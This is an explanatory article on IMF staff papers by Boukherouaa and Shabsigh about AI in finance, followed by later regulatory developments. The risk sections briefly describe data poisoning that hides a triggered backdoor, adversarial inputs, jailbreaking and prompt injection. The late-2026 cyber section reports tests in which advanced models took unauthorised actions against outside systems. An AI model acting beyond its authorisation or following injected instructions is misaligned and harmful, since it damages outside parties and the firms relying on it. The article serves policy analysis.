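# El Bachir Boukherouaa and his work at the IMF on artificial intelligence in finance

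## Who is El Bachir Boukherouaa, and how did he come to write about AI in finance?

El Bachir Boukherouaa is a data and technology manager who co-wrote two papers on artificial intelligence in finance at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member countries, monitors their economies and advises them. Ghiath Shabsigh, an IMF economist, co-wrote both. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Boukherouaa, Shabsigh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed how banks, investors and supervisors were using artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML), mainly systems that predict or classify from data. After ChatGPT drew public attention to generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Shabsigh and Boukherouaa, 2023) examined how it changed the risks.

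Boukherouaa did this work while in the IMF's Information Technology Department (ITD), which builds and runs the IMF's computer systems. A reader of either paper could easily mistake him for an economist in the Monetary and Capital Markets Department (MCM), which covers banking, financial markets, central banking and financial regulation.

### The two departments

The IMF's money comes mainly from subscriptions that countries pay when they join, and members in financial difficulty can borrow from this pool, according to its website. A staff of economists, lawyers, statisticians and technicians does the daily work. *Executive Directors & Management Team*, a page from the IMF's 2023 annual report, lists 18 departments. Some cover a region, such as Africa or Europe. MCM is one of the "functional" departments, each of which covers a field of policy or expertise. ITD is one of the "support services",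 along with human resources and facilities.

The IMF's *Tobias Adrian* (2025), a biography of MCM's director at the time, lists monetary policy, financial regulation, digital money, capital markets, the resolution of failing banks and the monitoring of countries' financial sectors among the department's areas of work. MCM also helps member countries build up their central banks and supervisors. Any paper on how a bank supervisor should treat machine learning falls within that remit.

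ITD mostly serves other IMF staff. On a recruitment page, the IMF describes a "Data and Economic Division" in ITD that supplies them with AI, machine learning, data and economic modelling tools. A vacancy notice that was online in April 2024, the IMF's *Economic Data System Engineer*, describes the daily work in more detail. An economist who follows a country needs long runs of figures on prices, trade, debt and much else, which arrive from many places in many formats. The division's engineers build systems to acquire, transform, share and chart the data and move them between platforms. They work with SDMX, an international standard for labelling statistics so that one institution's computers can read another's data. The job also included advising economists on their own data systems, and applicants needed experience using Microsoft's Azure AI services on large projects.

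Someone who manages work like this learns a good deal about where data come from and how errors get into them, but would not need to know much about bank regulation.

### What is on record about his career

The earliest trace of Boukherouaa's work is in *Big Data* (Hammer, Kostroch and Quirós, 2017), a September 2017 note on whether the by-products of digital life, such as web searches, phone records and card payments, could improve official statistics. Hammer, Kostroch and Quirós worked in a third department, Statistics. They thank Boukherouaa and his ITD colleagues for an "excellent IT-related contribution", and a one-page box on information technology and its governance is credited to him. Of the three publications, this is the only one in which a reader can separate his writing from a co-author's.

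The box begins with a 2000 estimate by the researchers Peter Lyman and Hal Varian that the world produced between one and two exabytes of unique information a year, or about 250 megabytes per person. It then turns to Doug Laney, an industry analyst who in 2001 described the three properties that people still use to define big data: volume, velocity and variety. Boukherouaa wrote that big data "demands rethinking of information technology and IT governance", which he considered a bigger problem than the size of the data. He described five areas where the IMF or a similar institution would have to change.

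He started with security and privacy. When a data set holds individual transactions, a public institution has to know where each source came from and whether its use meets national and international privacy standards, or it loses credibility. He then turned to the governance of research. The IMF had built its data-management processes around fixed products, namely papers for its Executive Board and the *World Economic Outlook*, its regular survey of the world economy. Those processes made sure staff preserved and documented the data that mattered. A big-data project might have no link to either product, so it would need its own rules on how long to keep data, when to destroy them, how to handle the cost of running large models, and how to share code and algorithms.

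The third change is the most surprising recommendation from an IT manager. He expected research projects to lead big data efforts themselves, "with technology playing a subsidiary role". Technology groups, he observed, exist to deliver software and keep it running, while big data research is iterative and may end in a new data set, a model or a chart, with no system to deploy. He also acknowledged that much of the best open-source tooling came from loosely organised volunteers who changed it constantly, and that supporting software that way at the IMF "would initially be countercultural". Last, he thought institutions would have to get over their reluctance to rent computing from cloud providers, since the cloud was cheap and quick to set up and its security was maturing fast. Hammer and colleagues report in their main text that the IMF had already started to provide a cloud service, and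 they put the typical first-year budget for one at about $250,000.

Two of his worries, the privacy of the people in the data and the rules for running models, reappear four years later as risks in the 2021 paper, although none of this earlier material is about financial stability. The connection is weak, since almost anyone writing about AI in a regulated industry would raise both. But it does show that he had been thinking about them as practical problems inside his own institution before he wrote about them as problems for banks.

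The 2021 paper has both departments on its cover, with MCM's name slightly wrong ("Money and Capital Markets"). It was part of a larger IMF effort. On 10 November 2021 the IMF held a public panel, *Managing Technology in Finance*, about three of its recent publications, which dealt with data governance, AI/ML in finance and resilience to cyberattacks. Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the IMF, moderated. The panellists came from outside the IMF: a British competition regulator, a deputy head of Singapore's central bank, the chief economist of the World Trade Organization, the economist Anton Korinek and a co-chair of a commission on cyberspace. Neither Boukherouaa nor Shabsigh was listed as a speaker.

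Their second paper, a 24-page note, appeared on 22 August 2023. That December, Boukherouaa spoke at The AI Summit New York, an industry conference. His speaker biography there, *EL Bachir Boukherouaa*, is the fullest description of his job. It lists him as Division Chief of the Data and Economics Division in the IMF's IT Department, and as an expert on big data, machine learning, artificial intelligence and predictive analytics. Conference biographies tend to overstate expertise, but the job title matches what the IMF has published about the department. The programme listed him in two sessions, one on 6 December about which policies and processes financial firms needed as regulation grew, and one the next day about how to win support for quantum computing inside an organisation.

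Searches for his name turn up no reliable information on his education, his earlier employers, the date he joined the IMF or any position he has held since 2023.

He may also no longer hold the 2023 title, because the division may no longer exist in that form. In the 2024 vacancy notice, the engineers who handle economic data belonged to the Data & Economics division. In a notice on the job site Impactpool, which was online in August 2026, the IMF places the economic data section in a "Data Platform Division". The work has also shifted, and in the newer notice the IMF seeks engineers who can prepare data for AI uses such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers.

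### Shabsigh and the other contributors

Shabsigh's background is in central banking and finance, as a reader of these papers would expect, with no sign of earlier work on machine learning. The IMF describes him in an undated biography as an assistant director in MCM and its lead expert on Islamic banking and finance. Before that he ran the division responsible for the IMF's financial sector work in the Middle East and Central Asia. He has a doctorate in monetary economics and international finance from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. In July 2020 he wrote an IMF Blog post with Tobias Adrian and Ashraf Khan, arguing that transparency makes central banks more effective and better trusted.

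People may wrongly assume that Boukherouaa worked in the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department (MCM), mainly because the subject falls under MCM and his better-documented co-author worked there. The title pages of the 2023 note list both names but no department, so readers would find nothing there to correct the mistake.

Six more people worked on the 2021 paper: Khaled AlAjmi, Jose Deodoro, Aquiles Farias, Ebru Iskender, Alin Mirestean and Rangachary Ravikumar. The cover lists them after the words "in collaboration with", but the citation on the IMF's website lists all eight names as equal authors. Ravikumar may have worked on the paper's cybersecurity section. According to the IMF, he joined MCM as a senior financial sector expert in October 2020, after a career at India's central bank, where he set up the group that examines banks' cybersecurity and IT.

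Deodoro's background was in data. His byline on a 2021 article in the IMF's magazine lists him as "owner" of a data-collection platform, which in IT departments usually means the person responsible for it. In that article, published a month before the paper, Deodoro, Malaika and colleagues (2021) warned that quantum computers would one day break the encryption that banks depend on. They wanted banks to identify every place they use vulnerable encryption and to build systems that can swap one algorithm for another. A search found no IMF pages giving the posts of AlAjmi, Farias, Iskender and Mirestean.

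The authors also thank Aditya Narain for comments. The World Economic Forum's page on Narain lists him as a deputy director of MCM who oversaw its work on financial supervision, regulation and fintech. So at least one senior person on the regulatory side read the paper before it came out.

No published account of how the project began or who wrote which part has come to light, so the division of work can only be inferred. The obvious guess is that ITD supplied the understanding of the technology and MCM the understanding of supervision. The contents of the 2021 paper fit that guess well enough. Its annex on how machine-learning algorithms work reads like a technologist's contribution, while its sections on central banking and prudential supervision (official oversight meant to keep banks and other financial firms sound) read like MCM's. But the line between the departments was blurry in practice.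 Ravikumar worked in MCM but specialised in examining computer systems, and two years after the paper Boukherouaa was on a conference programme to discuss regulation.

The order of the names is weak evidence that Shabsigh led the work, at least on the 2023 paper, where Shabsigh comes first on the cover despite the alphabet. Boukherouaa comes first on the 2021 paper, but that probably means nothing, because the order is alphabetical, as is the list of six collaborators. The e-mail addresses on that paper's copyright page start with Shabsigh's, followed by Boukherouaa's and then those of the six in alphabetical order. Shabsigh's position could also reflect seniority, and the order of names doesn't show who had the ideas.

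### Whose views the papers give

Both papers are staff work rather than statements of IMF policy, although the IMF published them in its own series. The 2021 paper appeared as a Departmental Paper, in a series for staff research on questions that matter to a whole region or to many countries. The 2023 note appeared as a Fintech Note, in a series that offers policymakers practical advice from staff. Each includes a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Board or its management. The Board's 24 directors, chosen by the member countries, conduct the IMF's business and approve its loans. Staff advice lacks the government backing that a position adopted by the Board would have, so it has to be judged on its reasoning.

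The IMF published both papers, and its panel in November 2021 promoted the ideas in the first, so the disclaimer does not mean that it disagreed with the views in them. Still, readers soon attribute those views to the IMF itself. Within about a month of the 2023 note, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) told clients that "according to the IMF" the authorities should watch generative AI more closely, although the recommendation was Shabsigh and Boukherouaa's.

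## What did his 2021 paper say about machine learning in finance?

*Powering the Digital Economy* surveys other people's research. Over 20 pages and three annexes, Boukherouaa and his colleagues sort published findings into uses, risks and policy responses, for readers who set financial policy and may know little about the technology. They conclude that regulators should "broadly welcome" AI/ML in finance while preparing for the problems it could cause.

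Most of the systems discussed in the paper predict something from past records. A lender might start with data on old loans, including facts about each borrower and whether the loan went bad. A learning algorithm searches for patterns that connect those facts with the outcome, and the lender applies the patterns to new applicants. According to the annex on algorithms, this differs from ordinary statistical fitting, where the analyst already knows the form of the formula and only has to estimate its numbers. In machine learning, the analyst doesn't need to know the form beforehand, and the result may not be a formula that can be written down.

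### The benefits, and who gets them

The most concrete evidence of benefits is about credit. Boukherouaa and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Khandani and co-authors in which machine learning cut banks' losses on delinquent customers by up to 25 percent. That figure is a maximum from a study that was already 11 years old, so it's a poor guide to what a typical bank would save. They also cite a 2002 study of automated mortgage underwriting, which found that more accurate predictions of default raised approval rates for underserved applicants. A lender could build a score for someone with no credit history from bill payments, social media activity and web searches.

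Central banks and supervisors had begun to use the same methods. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand was experimenting with about 550 economic indicators to estimate current GDP growth, and its results had so far beaten comparable statistical benchmarks. The Bank of Thailand used an AI system to analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings and check whether the boards were following the rules. Most money-laundering alerts at banks are false, and machine learning could reduce the false alarms, giving staff more time for suspicious cases.

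The industry-wide figures are less firm because they reflect expectations and potential rather than results. In one survey, 77 percent of financial firms expected AI to be of high or very high importance to them within two years, and the consultancy McKinsey put its potential value to banking at $1 trillion.

Boukherouaa and colleagues worried that poorer countries would miss out on the benefits of AI, which had so far gone mostly to advanced economies and a few emerging markets. Yet cheap credit scoring might help most in countries with no established credit registry, a central record of who has borrowed and repaid. Those countries often lacked investment, access to research and trained people. Language was another obstacle, because language-processing systems learn from large amounts of online text, which most languages lack. The co-authors also cited IMF research suggesting that AI could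 draw investment towards countries that had already automated, at the expense of jobs elsewhere.

### Risks inside a single firm

Embedded bias is systematic and unfair discrimination by a computer system against some people or groups. Boukherouaa and colleagues trace it mainly to training data. If a loan-approval model is trained on few applicants from some group, its predictions about that group are less certain, and it will tend to favour groups with more data. Even a large data set can record old prejudice. Their example is an Amazon recruiting tool that was trained on past hiring decisions favouring men and penalised any résumé containing the word "women". Developers can also add bias when they choose which facts a model should use. The paper also gives the opposing argument, that people are biased too and that a model's decisions may be easier to scrutinise than a person's. An auditor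 can, for example, run the same model on thousands of test applications.

Boukherouaa and his co-authors describe a trade-off between a model's flexibility and its explainability, the degree to which a person can say why the model gave a particular output. A flexible model can represent many different relationships in the data, and its flexibility grows with the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A linear model has few parameters. It multiplies each fact about a loan applicant by a weight and adds up the results, so a bank can tell the applicant how much her existing debt lowered her score. A deep-learning model may predict default better, but the bank can't get such a breakdown from it. One remedy is to build a simpler model that imitates the complex one and explain that instead, although the simpler model may not imitate it faithfully. Better explanations could also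 help outsiders manipulate the system, since they would know which inputs to change.

Attackers can target a model during training or after it is built. In data poisoning, they add doctored examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. This requires privileged access, but a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular input triggers it, and routine tests may never reveal the problem. An input attack alters the data given to a trained model. In the annex's example, a change too small for a person to see makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Attackers can also query a finished model to reconstruct it or recover some of its training data, and read-only access may be enough.

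A machine learning model can leak private data even without an attack. It may retain information about people in its training data and reveal it in its output, or infer someone's identity from patterns of behaviour in anonymized records. Boukherouaa and colleagues thought privacy law did not yet adequately address such risks, and they noted that the European Union's data protection regulation was not designed to deal with attacks that reconstruct training data.

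The last problem is robustness, which in the paper covers both sound governance and whether a model stays accurate when conditions change. The paper's example is from the worst of the pandemic, when average credit scores in the United States rose despite record job losses and rising defaults, because the scoring algorithms did not account for temporary relief measures. If a lender lets a jobless borrower pause her payments, no missed payment enters her file, and she appears as safe a borrower as when she had a salary.

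This illustrates well how a signal can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about machine learning in particular, because the same scores would have misled a simple linear model or a loan officer. Boukherouaa and colleagues state that the crisis hurt the performance of machine-learning models, but they give no figures for the size of the effect or for how older methods compared.

### How trouble could spread between firms

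Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and disrupts the whole. Boukherouaa and colleagues cover it in about a page of bullet points and refer readers to a 2020 working paper by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey for more detail. This part of the paper still matters most for a body like the IMF, because a bank can manage a biased model on its own but can do little about a model that its competitors also use.

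They first warn that a few suppliers could end up serving most of the market for AI/ML systems, because these systems are highly specialised and become more valuable as more people use them (network effects). A failure at one supplier would then hit many firms at once.

Banks that buy their models from the same few suppliers and train them on the same data will also tend to reach the same judgments about risk. The result is herding, where many firms or investors make the same decision at the same time.

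A made-up example, not from the paper, shows why this matters even if no bank makes more mistakes than before. Suppose ten banks each have a 5 percent chance of misjudging a class of borrowers, such as restaurant owners, in a given year. If each bank has its own model and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten err together is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they share one model, that probability is 5 percent, because they are all right or all wrong together. The expected number of banks in error is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in both cases. The middle row of the table covers a market with two suppliers whose models fail independently.

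| Arrangement | At least one bank errs | All ten err | Expected number in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 40 percent | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |
| Two models, five banks on each | 9.75 percent | 1 in 400 | 0.5 |
| One shared model | 5 percent | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |

When banks share a model, most years are quieter, but the bad years are much worse. If only one of ten banks wrongly rejects restaurant owners, the owners can apply to the other nine, but if all ten reject them, sound businesses close for lack of credit. If all ten instead lend too freely, they take losses at the same time, and no healthy bank is left to take over the lending.

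A more accurate shared model does not remove the problem. Suppose it errs only 1 percent of the time. Each bank is safer than with its own model, and a supervisor who examined the banks one by one would probably approve. But the chance that all ten err together is about 100 billion times higher than with ten separate, less accurate models. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people outside a decision, and advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) include externalities in their analysis of AI and systemic risk.

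Real banks fall between the extremes. Even models that banks build separately will share some mistakes, because the banks have the same economic history and often buy the same data. The 1-in-10-trillion figure is therefore far too optimistic for any real banking system, and switching from separate models to a shared one would make less difference than the table shows.

Boukherouaa and colleagues then discuss procyclicality, the tendency of lending and risk-taking to amplify booms and slumps. When defaults fall, banks lend more, and the easy credit helps borrowers keep up their payments, so defaults fall further. A loan committee that meets only once a month slows such a boom a little. The co-authors do not blame AI/ML for this loop, which has always been part of credit, but they argue that automation could speed it up and that models nobody can explain could make it harder to notice.

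A rare, severe shock would create conditions missing from the models' training data. If their risk estimates were wrong and firms acted on them at once, the reaction could spread the shock and make it harder for the authorities to respond. Firms might also struggle to predict how a counterparty's model would behave, leaving some with much less information than others. Boukherouaa and his colleagues are uncertain how this would affect financial stability.

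The paper ends with gaps in regulation. Technology companies often lead advances in machine learning, and financial supervisors have no authority over many of them. A supervisor could order a bank to fix its model, for example, but not the company that made it.

### The recommendations, and how general they are

Boukherouaa and his colleagues wanted any firm that makes significant use of AI/ML, especially in lending, to have a plan for detecting and reducing bias. The plan would disclose where the data came from and explain how the firm meets anti-discrimination law. Explainability requirements could vary with the impact of a model's decisions, so a model that refuses mortgages would face a stricter test than one that sorts customer e-mails. They wanted regulators to extend cybersecurity rules to attacks on models and training data, and to apply those rules to suppliers as well as banks.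 They also asked for clear minimum standards for the sector, supervisors with better technical skills, and more knowledge-sharing between countries, particularly with poorer ones.

Many of the paper's proposals are sensible, but few are specific enough for a supervisor to enforce. It includes no draft of the minimum standards. Singapore and the Netherlands had written principles specifically for AI in finance, while other authorities thought their existing governance rules were enough. Boukherouaa and his colleagues do not say who was right.

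The larger weakness of *Powering the Digital Economy* is that it never ranks the risks. An annex lists 18 of them in a table that gives each risk's source, category and possible form, but not its likelihood or size. Ordinary software failure gets one row, and so does a build-up of systemic risk because every lender judges borrowers the same way. The table omits procyclicality, although the main text gives it a paragraph. A supervisor with a budget for three new specialists could not use the annex to decide what they should work on.

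Boukherouaa and his co-authors set out to categorise the risks, and little data for ranking them existed in 2021. They acknowledge in the conclusion that users, developers and regulators did not yet fully understand the technology's strengths and weaknesses.

### What officials have measured since

Boukherouaa and colleagues referred to the "relatively high concentration" of AI/ML suppliers but did not give any supplier's market share. Officials have since tried to measure this concentration, with limited success. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (FSB, 2025). The report proposed indicators for authorities to track and included a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers. The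 FSB saw more competition in hardware but found that global technology companies controlled more parts of the AI supply chain than before.

The main obstacle was data. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB described monitoring as at an "early stage", with dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets among the hardest things to track. Testing the 2021 argument would require measuring both. A month later, Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, told a seminar in Helsinki that AI adoption had grown but was "not yet transformational", and that existing frameworks addressed many of the vulnerabilities.

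By late 2026 officials sounded more worried. In the foreword to the European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. The same issue included a study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes, in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. That extends the 2021 argument, which was mostly about firms making the same decision. For example, an outage would stop both a bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to pick shares, even though they may never make similar decisions.

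The study's figures on AI adoption are more reliable than any available in 2021, though they do not measure concentration. Roughly one in five EU enterprises across all industries used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points from the year before. The ECB's researchers warned that surveys from different sources were not directly comparable and called for better data on AI use.

The 2021 explanation of why suppliers become concentrated has some support. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* quotes minutes from the Bank of England's AI Consortium, whose members concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", especially in models and computing power, where alternatives can be scarce. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, but if the members are right, concentration will not go away as the market matures. The gap in regulation,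 at least, has narrowed. UK regulators can now directly oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt several financial firms, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets requirements for managing technology suppliers.

Herding has proved harder to study in real markets, so researchers have turned to simulations. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes Eurosystem research that compared two kinds of AI agent in simulated financial environments. One kind used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The other used large language models and was less coordinated but more unpredictable. If that holds outside the simulation, how much AI traders herd will depend on the kind of AI used, and a market could become less uniform and still be harder to supervise. Boukherouaa and colleagues expected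 uniformity to come from shared suppliers and data, and said little about how the type of model might matter.

The 2021 paper's section on cyber risk covers attacks on AI systems but not attackers who use AI, a risk that has since grown. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, cautioned finance ministers about the risks from frontier AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that the letter followed tests in which advanced models took unauthorised actions against outside systems. Bailey asked firms and their technology suppliers to "prepare for more severe scenarios involving simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". The paper's concern about a single point of failure still applies, and attackers are now more capable. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*,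 reported that the FSB followed in October 2026 with 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. These go some way towards the minimum standards that Boukherouaa and colleagues wanted, but the FSB cannot require anyone to follow them.

Boukherouaa and colleagues treated financial firms as users of AI in their 2021 paper, but many firms now also lend to AI companies or invest in them. The paper did not cover the risk this creates, which the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, has since taken up. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, wrote that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had gone from less than 1 percent of investment-grade bond issuance to 10 percent in two years. Some hyperscalers invest in AI developers that then buy computing from them. A fall in AI company valuations could therefore cause losses even at a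 bank that doesn't use AI.

Georgieva, the IMF's head, returned to the subject on 3 December 2026, in a speech at a conference that the IMF held with China's central bank. 葛 (2026), in *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？*, covered the speech for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Georgieva listed rising leverage, market concentration, circular financing and possibly stretched valuations among the risks of the AI boom, along with cyberattacks and herding by AI agents. Listed alongside leverage and valuations, "market concentration" probably refers to where investors have put their money more than to how many suppliers banks depend on. Yicai's account gives no estimate of how likely or costly herding would be, so she was still only naming that risk, as IMF staff had done in 2021.

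She also asked whether supervisors' existing tools were strong and broad enough for the speed and scale of the change. Her examples were capital requirements, which make banks fund themselves partly with money that can absorb losses, and concentration limits. Concentration limits usually cap how much a bank can have at stake with one borrower, so they would not stop ten banks from relying on the same model.

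## What did his 2023 note say that generative AI changes?

In August 2023, almost nine months after ChatGPT's launch, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa published a note on generative AI alone. They thought most of the risks from the 2021 paper still applied, and they reviewed them to see which ones the new technology altered. Generative AI differs in its output. A credit model takes in facts about a borrower and returns a score, while a large language model takes in text and returns more text.

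An appendix explains how this works. The model converts each word of a request into a list of numbers and adds information about the word's position. A step called self-attention then weighs how relevant the other words are to that word, so "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "loan". After many layers of this, the model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. The system adds one word and repeats the calculation for the next, without checking whether the finished sentence is true.

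### New problems inside a firm

A bank employee who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot sends it to another company. In 2023, such systems used what people typed for further training unless they opted out, and several didn't guarantee confidentiality. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa list six large banks that had reportedly barred staff from using ChatGPT. They also list three of the six (JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo) among firms that were building or considering their own generative AI tools, so the banks probably objected to the public service rather than the technology.

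Embedded bias also becomes harder to control. Developers of an ordinary credit model can try to limit it by choosing the training data carefully, but nobody can vet all the web text that a language model learns from. The wording of a request can add bias too. The co-authors also worried about search engine optimisation, the techniques websites use to appear higher in search results, because they expected marketers to start using it to influence what models learn. A lender could fill the web with pages calling its loans the safest available, and a chatbot trained on those pages might then recommend them. This is the most original point in the note, because the manipulation requires no hacking and may break no law. But they cite only a manuscript on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, and describe no actual case in finance.

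Generative models can hallucinate, or produce false but plausible statements, a problem with no close equivalent in the 2021 paper. Suppose an analyst asks for the capital ratio of a small bank that hardly appears in the training data. Sentences about capital ratios usually contain a percentage in the teens, so the model may well supply one, and the resulting report looks just like a correct one. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa feared that such errors would end up in risk assessments and customer profiles, and that chatbots would recommend the wrong products to customers who couldn't tell. They proposed partial remedies, such as training on narrower and better data, or connecting the model to a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relationships between them. The model would then interpret the question, and the answer would come from the database. They still expected hallucination to "remain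 a concern in the foreseeable future".

Synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to resemble real data statistically, could carry these flaws into other systems. Banks like synthetic data because it contains no real customers' information and costs little, and newcomers can use it to compete with firms that have large stores of records. Generative AI makes it easier to produce. But if the generator leaves out a rare kind of fraud, a detector trained on its output will miss that fraud too, and the bank may never trace the failure to its cause. The co-authors were unsure how much of this would happen.

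In their section on cybersecurity, the co-authors say that criminals could use generative AI to write more convincing phishing messages, impersonate people and make realistic fake video or audio. Criminals could also attack a bank's own model through "jailbreaking" (writing prompts that get around its rules) or "prompt injection" (slipping in malicious instructions). The co-authors thought tampering with training data was perhaps not yet a material risk, because models in 2023 relied on text from before 2021. That reason no longer applies, and with retrieval-augmented generation, anyone who can alter the documents a model looks up can change its answers without touching the training data.

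### Four routes to instability

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa set out the risks to the whole financial system in four short bullet points, without estimates of likelihood or cost.

The 2023 note begins with herding, which the 2021 paper attributed to shared suppliers and data, and adds that it can also come from public mood. In a boom, the web fills with optimistic text about, say, property companies. A model that draws on this text writes optimistic reports, investors who read them buy, and the higher prices lead to more optimistic text. Firms could fall into this loop even if their models came from different suppliers, as long as the models drew on the same web text. The language-model agents in the Eurosystem simulations were less coordinated, which is some reason to doubt how strong the effect would be, but those simulations did not expose the agents to press coverage of each other in a boom.

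False information could also spread from firm to firm. If one bank's model invents a default by a large borrower, that bank makes a bad decision. If many banks use the same supplier, several may receive the same false report and treat their agreement as confirmation. The co-authors add that the source of such a claim would be hard to trace.

The third danger is in trading. An AI system designed to make a profit but not properly trained in risk management could take on too much credit or market risk. Its owner might then be unable to pay its debts or sell its holdings quickly enough to raise cash. If many AI investment advisers recommend selling at the same moment, even a healthy fund may find no buyers.

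Finally, rumours or deliberately fabricated content could set off bank runs. A run can ruin a sound bank because most of a bank's money is in loans that it can't sell quickly at full price. For example, a bank might have 15 in cash and 85 in loans, and owe depositors 94, which leaves 6 of its own capital. A fake video of its chief executive admitting to huge losses leads depositors to withdraw 40. The bank pays out its 15 in cash and must raise the other 25 by selling loans. If buyers pay only 80 percent of what the loans are worth, it has to sell loans worth 31.25 and loses 6.25. That is more than its capital, so the bank becomes insolvent.

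Deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank exist to prevent bank runs, but the co-authors don't discuss how well they would work against a fabricated panic. Their effectiveness matters more than how realistic the video is. Rumours caused bank runs long before computers, so the case for a new risk depends on whether AI makes false stories so cheap to produce, quick to spread or believable that the authorities can't rebut them effectively.

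### The advice, and a more cautious tone

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa wanted people to supervise generative AI closely, in proportion to the harm it could do. They distinguished between AI that offers analysis or recommendations and AI that can "make and execute decisions". They also asked financial supervisors to build their capacity, watch how firms apply the technology, and talk more with industry and counterparts abroad. They expected regulation to take time and wanted these measures in the meantime.

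They suggested a company-run, or "enterprise-level", system as a partial remedy for leaks and hallucination. It keeps staff away from public chatbots and can learn from better data. They also warned that smaller institutions might find it too expensive and that its narrower data set could be easier to attack. A small bank may therefore have to choose between a public service with weaker confidentiality, a private one it can barely afford, and no service at all.

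The principle of proportionate supervision is sensible, but the advice is even less specific than in 2021. A bank would not learn from it who should check a chatbot's answers, how many to check, or at what error rate to switch the chatbot off.

The tone also changed, from "broadly welcome" in the 2021 paper by Boukherouaa and colleagues to "approached with caution" in the 2023 note. The change is easy to exaggerate, since the sentence that urges caution also credits generative AI with "great promise". The two publications also had different purposes. The 2021 paper surveyed uses at length, while the 2023 note has "Risk Considerations" in its title and gives most of its examples of use in a single box. The note also drew on only a few months of experience with ChatGPT.

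Outside the IMF, Mayer Brown's *Generative AI and the financial services industry* (2023) summarised the note mostly without criticism and repeated its advice about human supervision. getAbstract, which condenses business publications, recommended Shabsigh and Boukherouaa's note as an "informative report".

The note's appendix table of 11 language models is less reliable, because it contradicts itself. It lists Anthropic's Claude, released in March 2023, as achieving state-of-the-art results on GLUE, a test of language understanding, with a score of 92.2. Yet it lists a higher score on the same test, 94.2, for an earlier model, the Chinese WuDao 2.0, which it dates to June 2022. The table is a poor reference for the history of language models, but none of the note's risk analysis depends on it.

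### Hallucination and cyber risk in late 2026

The prediction about hallucination has held up, although models now differ widely. The firm Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent.

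The rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of all its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the rest, or about 5 percent of all questions. The table gives the same calculation for two other models. The share correct for Claude Opus 5.5 is estimated from its overall score, which is the share right minus the share wrong.

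| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 percent | 4 percent | about 2 percent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 percent | 11 percent | about 5 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 percent | 50 percent | about 17 percent |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. A bank whose staff check every answer might prefer it, while a bank that offers customers a chatbot might do better with a model that more often gives no answer. In 2023 Shabsigh and Boukherouaa wrote about hallucination as a property of the technology, but by late 2026 a bank could also compare models on it before buying one.

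Progress has been uneven. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an older version of the test and aren't directly comparable with the later ones. On the newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor.

These tests are general rather than financial. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original set as 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including business, law, health and software engineering. A bank's system with access to the bank's records could do much better or worse, so the results support the claim that hallucination persists but don't measure how often it misleads a lender.

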